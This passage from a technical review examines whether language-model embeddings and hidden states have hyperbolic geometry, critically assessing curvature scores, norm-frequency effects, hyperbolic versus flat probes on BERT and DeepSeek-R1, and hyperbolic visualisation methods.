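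The slip could also explain the plateau. In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have vectors many times longer than the others. If two such tokens lie close together, the score would be near 1 with the slip and near 0 with the correct formula. In that case, the middle layers would have a very low relative delta, but only because of these outliers.

This is a guess about the program, and the paper links to no code that could confirm it. Zhichao Yang and colleagues mention a control with a randomly initialised network but give no numbers for it. It is unclear what the scores measure, so until someone recomputes them, neither the scores nor the comparisons between layers, models or datasets support any conclusion about tree-likeness.

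### Radial order and word frequency

Menglin Yang and colleagues also measured the lengths of token embeddings, which are their distances from the origin. They chose four groups of words and counted how often each word occurs in the arithmetic problems. The table gives group averages, with frequencies as counted for LLaMA3-8B:

| Words | Frequency | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
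| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | 4,937 | 0.353 | 0.951 | 1.027 | 3.160 |
| how, much, many, time, cost | 2,710 | 0.456 | 1.222 | 1.429 | 3.561 |
| animal, fruit, number, color, size | 293 | 0.499 | 1.325 | 1.494 | 3.765 |
| dog, apple, purple, 380 and seven others | 97 | 0.569 | 1.364 | 1.501 | 3.998 |

In all four models, average length increases as frequency falls. The paper interprets this as a semantic hierarchy, with abstract terms near the origin and specific ones further out. But most of the difference is between function words and nouns, and function words such as "to" are not hypernyms of nouns such as "dog". Only the last two rows compare categories with their members, and they provide little evidence of a hierarchy. In LLaMA-13B, lengths range from 1.453 to 1.532 for the category words and from 1.470 to 1.526 for the specific words, so the second range lies entirely inside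 the first. The same is true of LLaMA-7B, and the ranges overlap in the other two models. The category words are also two to three times as frequent as the specific ones, so frequency could explain even a clear gap.

Frequency and generality are hard to separate in ordinary text. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) describes the common observation that general words tend to occur more often and in more varied contexts. Dhingra and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained hyperbolic word embeddings, whose distance from the origin mostly tracked rarity.

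The variety of contexts in which words occur can by itself order their vectors by length. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram vectors trained on 17 million words of text. For each word, they computed how much the distribution of its neighbours differs from that of all words in the text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is 0.04 for "the", which occurs next to almost anything, and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. Among words that occur more than 1,000 times, this divergence accounts for 83% of the variation in squared vector length.

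Their explanation doesn't require curvature. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from inner products. A vector at the average position predicts roughly the overall word frequencies, and a vector further from the average predicts something more specific. Oyama and colleagues extend the argument to the hidden states from which a language model predicts the next token, but it doesn't directly cover the input embeddings that Menglin Yang and colleagues measured.

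Word frequency only partly explains vector length. Rare words have unreliable statistics, which inflates their divergence and vector length, but Oyama and colleagues found that length still helped to tell hypernyms from hyponyms after they corrected for this. They also point out that frequency is a strong baseline. An earlier method based on the same divergence identified hypernyms with 80% precision but did no better than counting words.

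*Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) comes closest to a direct test. It compares word vectors trained on ordinary text with vectors trained on artificial text generated from WordNet. Hypernyms and hyponyms had clearly different lengths in the vectors trained on WordNet text, but not in those trained on ordinary text. Flat vectors can therefore encode hierarchy in their length, given suitable training text. Language models still need a test that compares hypernyms and hyponyms that are equally frequent in the training text.

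Menglin Yang and colleagues also argue from token frequencies, which follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.9. This power law is a property of the text and would be the same for a network with random weights. To connect it with hyperbolic space, they assume that frequency falls exponentially with distance from the origin and that the density of tokens also changes exponentially. The printed derivation yields an exponent below 1, probably because of a sign error. Even with the sign corrected, it assumes the arrangement it is meant to support. Yang and colleagues caution that a power law does not guarantee a hierarchy and that the link between frequency and length is only a correlation.

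Fitting many rare tokens far from the origin doesn't require curved space, either. In a flat space of 4,096 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 5 × 10¹⁷.

### Growth of neighbourhoods

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated curvature by counting neighbours. On a smooth surface with n dimensions, the volume within a small distance r of a point is approximately

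v(r) = K rⁿ (1 − Ric · r² / (6(n + 2))),

where K is a constant and Ric is the scalar curvature, which is negative in hyperbolic space. They used the number of tokens within distance r as an estimate of the volume. If this number grows faster than a power of r, the formula gives a negative curvature.

The median estimates for tokens without digits were −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma 7B and −5,036 in Mistral 7B. These values depend on the units of length, so Mistral's large number may simply mean that its embeddings are short.

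The sign of the estimate is also unreliable, because the method uses straight-line distances instead of distances along the surface. In their appendix, Robinson and colleagues used straight-line distances on a circle, which has no intrinsic curvature, and got a median estimate of −1.29. Because the circle bends, more of it lies within a given straight-line distance of a point than within the same distance along the curve, so the count of nearby points grows too fast. For a sphere, whose true value is 2, the median estimate was −0.91.

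Uneven density can also make the method find negative curvature in flat space. The method assumes that tokens are spread roughly evenly. If you count the homes within r kilometres of a village outside a large city, the number grows faster than r² as the circle reaches the city, even though the ground is flat. Similarly, in a cloud of normally distributed points in flat space, the method would assign negative curvature to any point further out than is typical. Rare tokens have longer vectors than common ones, so the density of tokens is unlikely to be even.

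Token embeddings may not lie on a smooth surface whose curvature can be measured. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests whether the neighbourhood of each token in several open models looks like a smooth, relatively flat surface, and often rejects this hypothesis. A curvature estimate has no clear meaning at a token where the hypothesis is rejected.

*HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) argues for building hyperbolic language models based on another kind of Ricci curvature, computed on graphs that link nearby tokens. In several ordinary models, most tokens have negative curvature. In a graph, this means that a node's neighbours have few links to one another. That is true of the branching points of a tree, but also of many sparse graphs with no hierarchy.

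*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) links nearby token embeddings in six models and compares the resulting graphs with random ones. The number of links per token follows a power law with an exponent of 2.19, which network researchers often associate with hyperbolic geometry. However, the hubs aren't general concepts, since at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links in every model contain no letter or digit. The graphs differ from those of random points mainly in being more fragmented. Their largest connected piece holds 2–13% of the tokens, compared with 17–55% for normally distributed points with the same average number of links. A single taxonomy with common ancestors would more naturally produce one large piece.

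### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

The evidence for curvature is weak, but language models do encode hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation that works in flat space, based on the observation that closely related words tend to occur near each other in text.

Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the overall shares of the two words. The theory measures their association by

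M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j).

This value is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2. Because the formula compares P_ij with P_i P_j, two words don't get a high value just for being common. Earlier work showed that word2vec, the method that introduced skip-gram, learns vectors whose inner products approximately equal M.

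Nava and Wyart then make two assumptions about words in a taxonomy. M_ij depends only on the number of links between the two words, apart from noise, and it is positive and falls as the number of links grows. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words within 16 words of each other, for 11,735 WordNet nouns chosen to avoid ambiguity. The average association at distance d was close to

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d),

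which is 0.57 for one link, 0.17 for two and 0.05 for three. Individual pairs vary around these averages. In a further check, association still fell with distance among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth.

The theorems are about the principal components of the resulting vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Each word has a coordinate along each component, and the component's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for.

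The first theorem shows that, for a tree in which every node above the bottom level has two children, the components can be chosen so that each is one of two types. A depth component gives all words on the same level the same value. A split component belongs to one node and has opposite values on that node's two branches and 0 everywhere else. The proof uses the fact that swapping the two branches below a node leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so a component can be chosen that either stays the same under the swap or changes sign.

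The second theorem orders the components by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth component in which all words have the same sign. Among the splits, the leading component for a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a shorter one, so broad divisions come before fine ones.

For the small taxonomy of animals used earlier, the fitted formula gives these leading components:

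| Eigenvalue | animal | bird | owl | parrot | mammal | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The second component separates birds from mammals. Of the next two, one separates owl from parrot and the other separates dog from cat. These two have equal eigenvalues, so they can mix in real data, and a measured component might contrast owl and dog with parrot and cat.

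### Why this hierarchy is flat

All seven eigenvalues in this example are positive, so seven ordinary Euclidean vectors have exactly these inner products. The same is true of any tree if association decays exponentially. The vectors fully determine the taxonomy, because more links between two concepts always mean a smaller inner product and a larger distance.

The theory also gives all the vectors the same length, because the inner product of a word with itself is f(0) at every depth in the hierarchy. The embedding therefore represents the hierarchy without placing general words like "animal" closer to the origin than specific ones like "owl". Distances in the embedding also level off, with words one, two, three and four links apart separated by 1.67, 1.90, 1.96 and 1.98. In a faithful hyperbolic embedding, distance would grow in proportion to the number of links.

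This flat arrangement has a relative delta of 0.11, about the same as that of Gemma-7B's token embeddings. The two scores come from different sets of words, but their similarity is another reason not to treat a score in this range as a sign of curvature.

### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test the predictions, Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions from the Wikipedia counts. They then sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root concepts such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the first k components in the data with the first k in the theory, using the score

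g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where the columns of U and V are the two sets of components and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space, and k/15 on average for a random one.

The alignment was well above that obtained after shuffling the words across the vocabulary. It was also higher than in a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places in the tree, so the words being related can't alone explain the result. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most of them still scored above the stricter control. Replacing the exponential with a power law made no qualitative difference. The paper plots these results but doesn't state average scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the geometry the theory accounts for.

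The same pattern appears in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The model compares these vectors with its final hidden state to score each possible next token. Nava and Wyart first rescaled the vectors to vary equally in every direction, but the result holds without this step. In hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the alignment was much weaker, though still above both controls. Those tests gave the models a single word with no sentence around it. The theory therefore describes a model's vocabulary better than its processing of text.

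Nava and Wyart also reconsider an earlier finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that, in Gemma, the step from a general concept's vector to a more specific concept's vector is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. Park and colleagues had predicted this because changing "bird" to "fish" should not affect whether the model is talking about an animal. Nava and Wyart applied the same procedure to artificial vectors built only from their fitted formula and found nearly perpendicular steps there too. The pattern is therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

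The theory leaves out words with several meanings, and its exact results hold only for trees in which every node on a level has the same number of branches, a condition real taxonomies don't meet. It also doesn't explain why association decays with distance, which it takes as an observed fact.

Nava and Wyart did not test a hyperbolic alternative either, so their results show that curvature is unnecessary but don't rule it out. The hyperbolic and co-occurrence accounts predict different distances between remote concepts. In a faithful hyperbolic embedding, concepts 12 links apart are about twice as far apart as concepts 6 links apart, while in the co-occurrence theory the two distances are nearly equal. Measuring the distances between such pairs in a language model, with word frequency held constant, would test curvature more directly than measuring relative delta or vector length.

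## Do hyperbolic probes find hierarchy that linear probes miss?

A hidden state holds many kinds of information. If a hierarchy occupies only a small part of the state, distances between whole vectors barely reflect the hierarchy, but a probe can search for that part. Much of the evidence on hyperbolic probes comes from grammar, where the tree describes how the words in a sentence depend on each other.

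### The structural probe

In a parse tree of this kind, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" has "chef" one link from "was". "Store" is four links from "was", although it stands right next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly older language model. Their probe is a single matrix B that picks out part of the hidden state h. In the notation of *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), training minimises

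(1/s²) Σ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

for each sentence, where s is the number of words and d_T(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, a program connects all the words using the links with the smallest total distance.

The companion article *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distance works considerably better than plain distance. Euclidean space can represent any tree exactly under squared distance, so a Euclidean probe that uses squared distance is the right baseline for a hyperbolic probe. In the article, a probe's success means only that the model encodes the tree in a form that the probe can extract.

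### Adding a map into the ball

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, replaced flat distance with distance in the Poincaré ball. Their probe has two matrices, P and Q:

| | Structural probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of word i | Bhᵢ | qᵢ = exp₀(Q log₀(exp₀(Phᵢ))) |
| Predicted tree distance | ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² | d(qᵢ, qⱼ)² |
| Predicted depth | ‖Bhᵢ‖² | d(qᵢ, 0)² |

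The inner exponential and logarithmic maps cancel, so qᵢ = exp₀(Ahᵢ) with A = QP. Chen, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Q is redundant in theory but keep it because it makes training more stable.

For depth, the Poincaré probe and the flat structural probe are the same function. The exponential map puts a vector v at distance 2‖v‖ from the centre of the ball, so the predicted depth is ‖2Ahᵢ‖², which is what a structural probe with B = 2A predicts. Yet the paper reports that the Poincaré probe identified the top word of the sentence 91.3% of the time in BERT-base, and the flat probe 88.0%. Curvature can't explain that gap, so it must come from something in the training.

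Squared distance is also an odd choice for a hyperbolic probe, because Sarkar's theorem concerns plain distance. Under squared distance, siblings one link from their parent should be √2 apart. Perpendicular links give that distance in flat space but 1.51 in hyperbolic space, which is slightly too far. The usual argument that trees need hyperbolic space therefore doesn't predict that this probe will outperform a linear one.

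### Syntax in BERT

The Poincaré probe performs better, at least compared with the linear probe. The table shows the percentage of true links recovered and the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. The Poincaré probe used 64 dimensions.

| Vectors | Links, flat | Links, Poincaré | Correlation, flat | Correlation, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
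| ELMo, before any context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word position only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The top two rows are controls, whose vectors contain no syntax beyond what single words or their order reveal. A probe that scored highly on them would be working out the grammar on its own. When Chen, Fu and colleagues added a recurrent layer to their probe, its score on the context-free ELMo vectors rose from 25.8 to 74.1. Without that layer, the Poincaré probe scores no higher than the flat one on either control.

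The hyperbolic probe's advantage is larger for longer sentences, which tend to have deeper trees, and for links between words that are far apart. Chen, Fu and colleagues suggest that flat probes underestimate how much deep syntax BERT encodes, but they state that their results do not prove that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

### Curvature or any non-linearity?

The exponential map makes the Poincaré probe non-linear, while its rival is linear. In an appendix, Chen, Fu and colleagues therefore gave the flat probe two matrices with an ordinary activation function between them. These are the percentages of links recovered:

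| Probe | Random vectors | ELMo, before context | Word position | BERT-base, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, linear | 18.7 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 79.9 |
| Flat, ReLU | 21.5 | 29.5 | 48.5 | 84.0 |
| Flat, sigmoid | 22.0 | 29.8 | 47.8 | 84.5 |
| Flat, tanh | 22.2 | 29.6 | 48.2 | 84.0 |
| Poincaré | 19.9 | 25.8 | 45.7 | 83.7 |

All three non-linear flat probes do slightly better than the Poincaré probe on BERT. This is the paper's most important result, and it weakens the main text's argument. The Poincaré probe still has the advantage of scoring lower on the controls. Its gap between BERT and context-free ELMo is 57.9 points, compared with about 54.5 for the non-linear flat probes. If a good probe separates vectors with syntax from vectors without it, the Poincaré probe is a little better. The comparisons by sentence length tested the Poincaré probe only against the linear flat probe, so a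 flat probe with a ReLU might handle long sentences just as well.

The gap is much wider in two dimensions. When Chen, Fu and colleagues trained probes for distance and depth together, the flat probe recovered 24.3% of links and the standard Poincaré probe 40.5%. This fits the general pattern that curvature helps most when there are few dimensions. But when the curvature was reduced from −1 to −0.1, the Poincaré probe still recovered 38.7%. At −0.1, a word placed correctly four links below the top of the tree lies on a circle only about 7% longer than a flat circle of the same radius. It's hard to see how so little curvature could add 14 points, and training may again be part of the explanation.

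White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, improved on the linear probe without any hyperbolic geometry or extra parameters. Their best distance is given by

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a constant. It grows with flat distance at first, then levels off. On multilingual BERT it recovered more links in all six languages tested, with gains from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. The correlation with tree distances, however, fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

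White and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly. Their distance always rises when ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ rises, so for a given B it ranks all pairs of words as the linear probe does. The tree and the rank correlation depend only on this ranking, so a linear probe with the same B would score just as well, but ordinary training didn't find it. The formula given for their linear baseline also uses plain distance instead of the squared distance that Hewitt and Manning preferred, which may have made that baseline too weak.

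Hyperbolic distance, by contrast, can change the ranking, because it depends on how far the two points lie from the origin as well as on the gap between them. But the success of a distance that levels off shows how much a probe's score can depend on the loss, even when the information in the model stays the same.

### Sentiment

Chen, Fu and colleagues also trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each probe has one point for "positive" and one for "negative", and classifies a sentence by how close its words lie to each. On BERT-base's ninth layer, the Poincaré probe got 84.9% right and the flat one 81.7%. On the tenth layer, the scores were 84.2% and 83.5%. With 1,067 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only the ninth-layer gap is large enough to suggest a real difference.

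When the two points were fixed in advance instead of learned, the flat probe dropped to 78.4% and 79.1%, while the Poincaré probe stayed above 84%. The paper takes this as a strong sign that BERT encodes sentiment in a special geometric way. However, the fixed points were 2 units apart in flat space and 4 apart in the ball, so the test changed the scale as well as the curvature. The words the Poincaré probe placed nearest "positive", such as "funky" and "lively", make more sense than the flat probe's "latch" and "testify". But two opposite poles barely form a hierarchy, and flat space can easily represent them.

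### Reasoning chains in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5

The most striking gap between hyperbolic and flat probes comes from a short 2026 workshop paper, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, by the same author, describes the experiments in more detail. The study compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard chat model. Both have 28 layers and 3,584-dimensional hidden states.

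The test material is 1,000 logic problems from PrOntoQA, a collection of artificial puzzles solved by chains of one to five inferences. The probes map hidden states to five dimensions, either flat or in a Poincaré ball with c = 0.5, and predict differences in reasoning depth. At the final layer, numbered 27, the results were:

| | DeepSeek, flat | DeepSeek, hyperbolic | Qwen, flat | Qwen, hyperbolic |
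|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.488 | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| Average distance error | 0.562 | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.104 |

The flat probe did well on DeepSeek too, with a correlation of about 0.97 up to layer 21. The correlation fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and then collapsed. The hyperbolic probe's correlation stayed above 0.90 at all eight layers tested.

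These targets are chains, not branching trees. A chain of five steps fits on a straight line without distortion in either flat or hyperbolic space. The author points this out and concludes that the model's own geometry must favour the hyperbolic probe, but the explanation may be more mundane. If a hyperbolic probe places a chain along a line through the centre of the ball, the hyperbolic distances are exactly twice the flat distances before the exponential map. The same matrix would then give a flat probe the same rank correlation. So either the hyperbolic probe used its non-linearity to fit the data in some other way, or the flat probe's training failed to find a good matrix.

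The published account doesn't rule out a training failure in the flat probe. Both probes used plain distance, which suits a chain, and had five dimensions. But the training procedure includes two measures for numerical stability (a limit on how far the matrix can stretch vectors and a rescaling of distances), and the account mentions no separate tuning for the flat probe. A flat probe with a ReLU would be an obvious control. Another would be to predict depth from text length, since longer chains of inference usually need more words.

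The proposed explanation for the collapse is compression. Between layers 25 and 27, the effective number of dimensions in the DeepSeek model's hidden states falls from 45.5 to 25.8. This explanation seems weak, because a chain needs only one dimension. The comparison between the models is also harder to interpret because DeepSeek built its version from Qwen2.5-Math, not from the general model behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

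A further experiment tested hyperbolic probes on "thinking tokens", words such as "wait", "so" and "therefore" that make up about 6.7% of the text. At layer 27, the correlation was 0.871 on these tokens, 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average of all tokens. At layers 19, 23 and 25, the thinking tokens did worse than the average of all tokens. These scores are for hyperbolic probes only, so they don't help to compare geometries. But the choice of tokens changed the correlation at layer 27 by as much as 0.48, which matches the effect of the choice of geometry in the main experiment.

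Linear probes have worked on branching trees in the same family of models. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked R1-distilled Qwen models to find the path between two nodes of a small binary tree, and probed the hidden states of the nodes named in the answer. A linear map to at most five dimensions recovered tree distances well, especially in the middle-to-late layers. A map trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 also worked on trees of depth 3 and 4. Some of this success may come from the nodes' positions in the written answer, because two nodes on a shortest path are as many steps apart in the answer as in the tree. Half of the problems partly avoid this shortcut by routing the path through a third node.

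### Linear maps for taxonomies

The co-occurrence paper by Nava and Wyart cites three linear results on taxonomies proper. In the oldest, from 2014, Ruiji Fu and colleagues found that linear maps could predict a word's hypernym from its skip-gram vector. The other two use the hidden states of language models.

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the structural probe to WordNet's nouns. They trained a linear map to 200 dimensions so that squared distances would match the number of links between nouns, then tested it on nouns left out of training. The best correlation was 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 for Llama 2 13B. The probe recovered part of WordNet's structure, but the same kind of probe reached 0.82 on parse trees in Llama 2 13B.

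A hyperbolic probe might close some of that gap, and WordNet would be a much better test than chains of inferences because it is large and branches heavily. Orhan and colleagues avoided non-linear probes on principle, because a sufficiently flexible probe can recover the target distances from almost any representation, and because the next layer of a network can use linearly readable information directly. A hyperbolic probe with one matrix is much less flexible than that, but it would need the same controls that Chen and Fu's team used.

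Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, predicted ancestors instead of distances. For each level of a hierarchy they estimated a linear map

parent ≈ W · child + b

from the hidden state of, say, "Osaka" to that of "Japan". Inverting this map gives each parent a direction, and a new child goes to the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's hidden state. They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

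They then changed the hidden states to see whether these directions affect the model's output. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now considered Germany more likely than France. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
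| Correct parent | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Prediction changed as intended | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Maps trained on one domain often identified parents in another, but they were much less effective at changing the model's predictions there. In Qwen3 14B, a probe identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, while the intervention succeeded for only 12%. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe finds, whatever the probe's geometry.

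### Testing whether a model uses curvature

The exponential map is invertible, so applying it to a hidden state adds no information. If a hyperbolic probe fits better than a linear one, its formula for distance is useful. Showing that the model computes with curvature also requires showing that the model's behaviour follows that formula.

The interventions so far have used flat geometry. They include the edits by Sakata and colleagues and a test in which Dawes and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that their probes had identified in the 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell far more than after deleting six random dimensions, but about as much as after deleting the six directions of greatest variation in the model's written reasoning, so the damage may not be specific to the tree. Ma (2026) does use hyperbolic geometry, adding a small component whose distance from the origin is meant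 to show how close a model is to a solution. Because this component guides the model from outside, an improvement would not show that ordinary models already use a hyperbolic signal.

A direct test would move a hidden state from one concept to another along two paths. Suppose a hyperbolic probe places animal at the centre, with owl and dog each 5 units away in perpendicular directions. An experimenter could change only the part of the hidden state for "owl" that the probe reads, until it matches the same part for "dog". Halfway along a straight path, the state is 3.5 units from the centre. Halfway along the shortest hyperbolic path, it is only 0.88 units away, close to animal. If the model uses this geometry, it should treat the concept at this second midpoint as an animal of no particular kind.

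This works only if the points lie far from the centre. At 0.3 units out, the two halfway points are 0.212 and 0.209 units from the centre, too similar to produce different behaviour. Shortening a vector might also make a model less specific for reasons unrelated to curvature. Owl and parrot are a better pair because their common ancestor, bird, lies away from the centre. A path that only shortens the vector should lead towards animal, while the hyperbolic path should pass near bird.

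In the flat encoding with perpendicular links, the point halfway between owl and parrot keeps everything that makes something a bird, plus half of what distinguishes an owl and half of what distinguishes a parrot. A model that uses this encoding should still make owls and parrots more likely than robins at that point. If the model instead uses the probe's hyperbolic geometry, a robin should be about as likely as either at the hyperbolic halfway point.

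## What can hyperbolic maps of neural representations show?

In 1995 John Lamping, Ramana Rao and Peter Pirolli presented a browser that draws a large tree inside a Poincaré disk. If the links are long enough, every node has almost as much room for its children as its parent had, so the whole tree fits on the screen. Nodes look large near the centre and tiny near the rim, as through a fisheye lens. The program brings a distant branch into focus by moving the entire tree with a transformation that preserves hyperbolic distances.

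The browser starts from a known tree, whereas researchers who map cells, neurons or network activations have only measurements and hope the map will reveal a tree. A map needs no labels, unlike a probe, which learns from known tree distances. It can therefore reveal a hierarchy nobody thought to look for, but it can also suggest one that isn't there.

### Recovering points from distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points so that the distances between them match a given table. De Sa and colleagues found an exact hyperbolic version, h-MDS, for tables of distances between points in hyperbolic space. The method replaces each distance with its cosh, which for c = 1 is minus the Lorentzian inner product of the two points, and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. With a suitable choice of origin, the one positive eigenvalue gives the time-like coordinates and the negative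 eigenvalues give the spatial ones. For two points 2 units apart, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 3.76 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 4.76 and −2.76. Both points get a time-like coordinate of 1.54, and their spatial coordinates are 1.18 and −1.18. This puts them on opposite sides of the origin, each 1 unit from it, which matches the original distance of 2.

The cosh magnifies errors in long distances. At a distance of 10, a 1% error changes the matrix entry by about 10%. De Sa and colleagues also warn that the solutions may need high numerical precision. Studies of biological data therefore often use gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the table and the map. Some versions preserve only the order of the distances, as in *Hyperbolic odorant mixtures as a basis for more efficient signaling*.

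The choice of distance also matters. *Serotonergic modulation of motor subspace dynamics drives a sleep-independent quiescent state* maps motor neurons using the distance √(2(1 − C)), where C is the correlation between two neurons' activities, and fits the curvature along with the positions. Any two uncorrelated neurons are therefore √2 apart, so a population of mostly uncorrelated neurons would look like a star, which is a perfect tree with no levels.

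### Finding principal directions

Chami, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *HoroPCA*, adapt principal component analysis (PCA) to points that already lie in hyperbolic space. They represent a direction by a point p on the edge of the Poincaré ball, and a point's coordinate in that direction is

B_p(x) = ln( ‖p − x‖² / (1 − ‖x‖²) ).

This coordinate is 0 at the centre, −1.10 at the point halfway to p in the picture, and 1.10 at the point halfway to the edge on the opposite side. Points with the same coordinate form a horosphere, a sphere that touches the edge of the ball at p. HoroPCA slides points along horospheres until they reach a lower-dimensional surface, so their coordinates in the chosen directions stay the same.

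Earlier methods move each point to the nearest place on the surface. This shortens any path at least r units away from the surface by a factor of at least cosh r, which is about 74 when r = 5. HoroPCA reduced average distortion by up to 77% compared with earlier methods.

### Keeping neighbours together

In *Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data*, Klimovskaia, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) map cells by their gene activity. Their method links each cell to the cells most like it and measures longer distances along these links, through intermediate stages of development. It then arranges the cells in the disk to preserve these relationships.

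In a hyperbolic map of 40,000 cells from the roundworm *C. elegans*, mature cell types lay towards the rim. Distance from a chosen root cell agreed well with the age of the embryo, except at very early stages. Flat methods also did well on data with simple branching, but they did much worse on the *C. elegans* data. But none of the ten rival methods used the same procedure with flat distances, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

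The Euclidean method t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that one point is chosen as another's neighbour, then looks for a map with similar probabilities. *CO-SNE* (Guo, Guo and Yu, 2021) uses hyperbolic distances instead. In its map, the probability for a pair at distance d is proportional to 1/(d² + γ²), with γ = 0.1. Adapting t-SNE directly would give γ = 1, which pushes dissimilar points apart too weakly. A second loss keeps each point's distance from the centre close to its original value.

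Guo and colleagues report that CO-SNE captured the developmental hierarchy of 532 mouse blood cells better than HoroPCA did. But the data were Euclidean vectors that they had scaled to fit inside the ball, so the radius that CO-SNE preserved was only each vector's length. The data also weren't centred on the origin.

Large maps are slow to compute because 40,000 cells form 800 million pairs. *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (2013) divides a flat map into nested squares and treats the points in a distant square as one, so the work for n points grows like n log n instead of n². Accelerated versions of hyperbolic t-SNE adapt this grouping to the disk.

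*Hyperbolic network embedding via dimensional annealing and Barnes–Hut approximation* (Jhun, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut to map networks. The method also addresses local minima. In its model, two unlinked nodes can't pass each other on a circle, because the loss becomes infinite when they meet. The method temporarily adds a dimension so the nodes can go around each other, then gradually flattens it. In most tests, the resulting maps fitted better than those of Mercator, a leading method.

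### Returning a tree instead of a map

A program can also return the hierarchy itself. *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020) presents TreeRep, which builds a tree directly from a table of distances without using curved space.

The distances between any three points fit a tree with one extra node in the middle. In the small taxonomy used earlier, owl and parrot are 2 apart and each is 4 from dog. The extra node is then 1 from owl, 1 from parrot and 3 from dog, which matches the position of bird. A fourth point can attach at any of these four nodes or along any of the three links. Cat attaches to the link between bird and dog, at a point 1 unit from dog, and the new node there is mammal. TreeRep groups the remaining points by which of these seven places they attach to, then repeats the process within each group.

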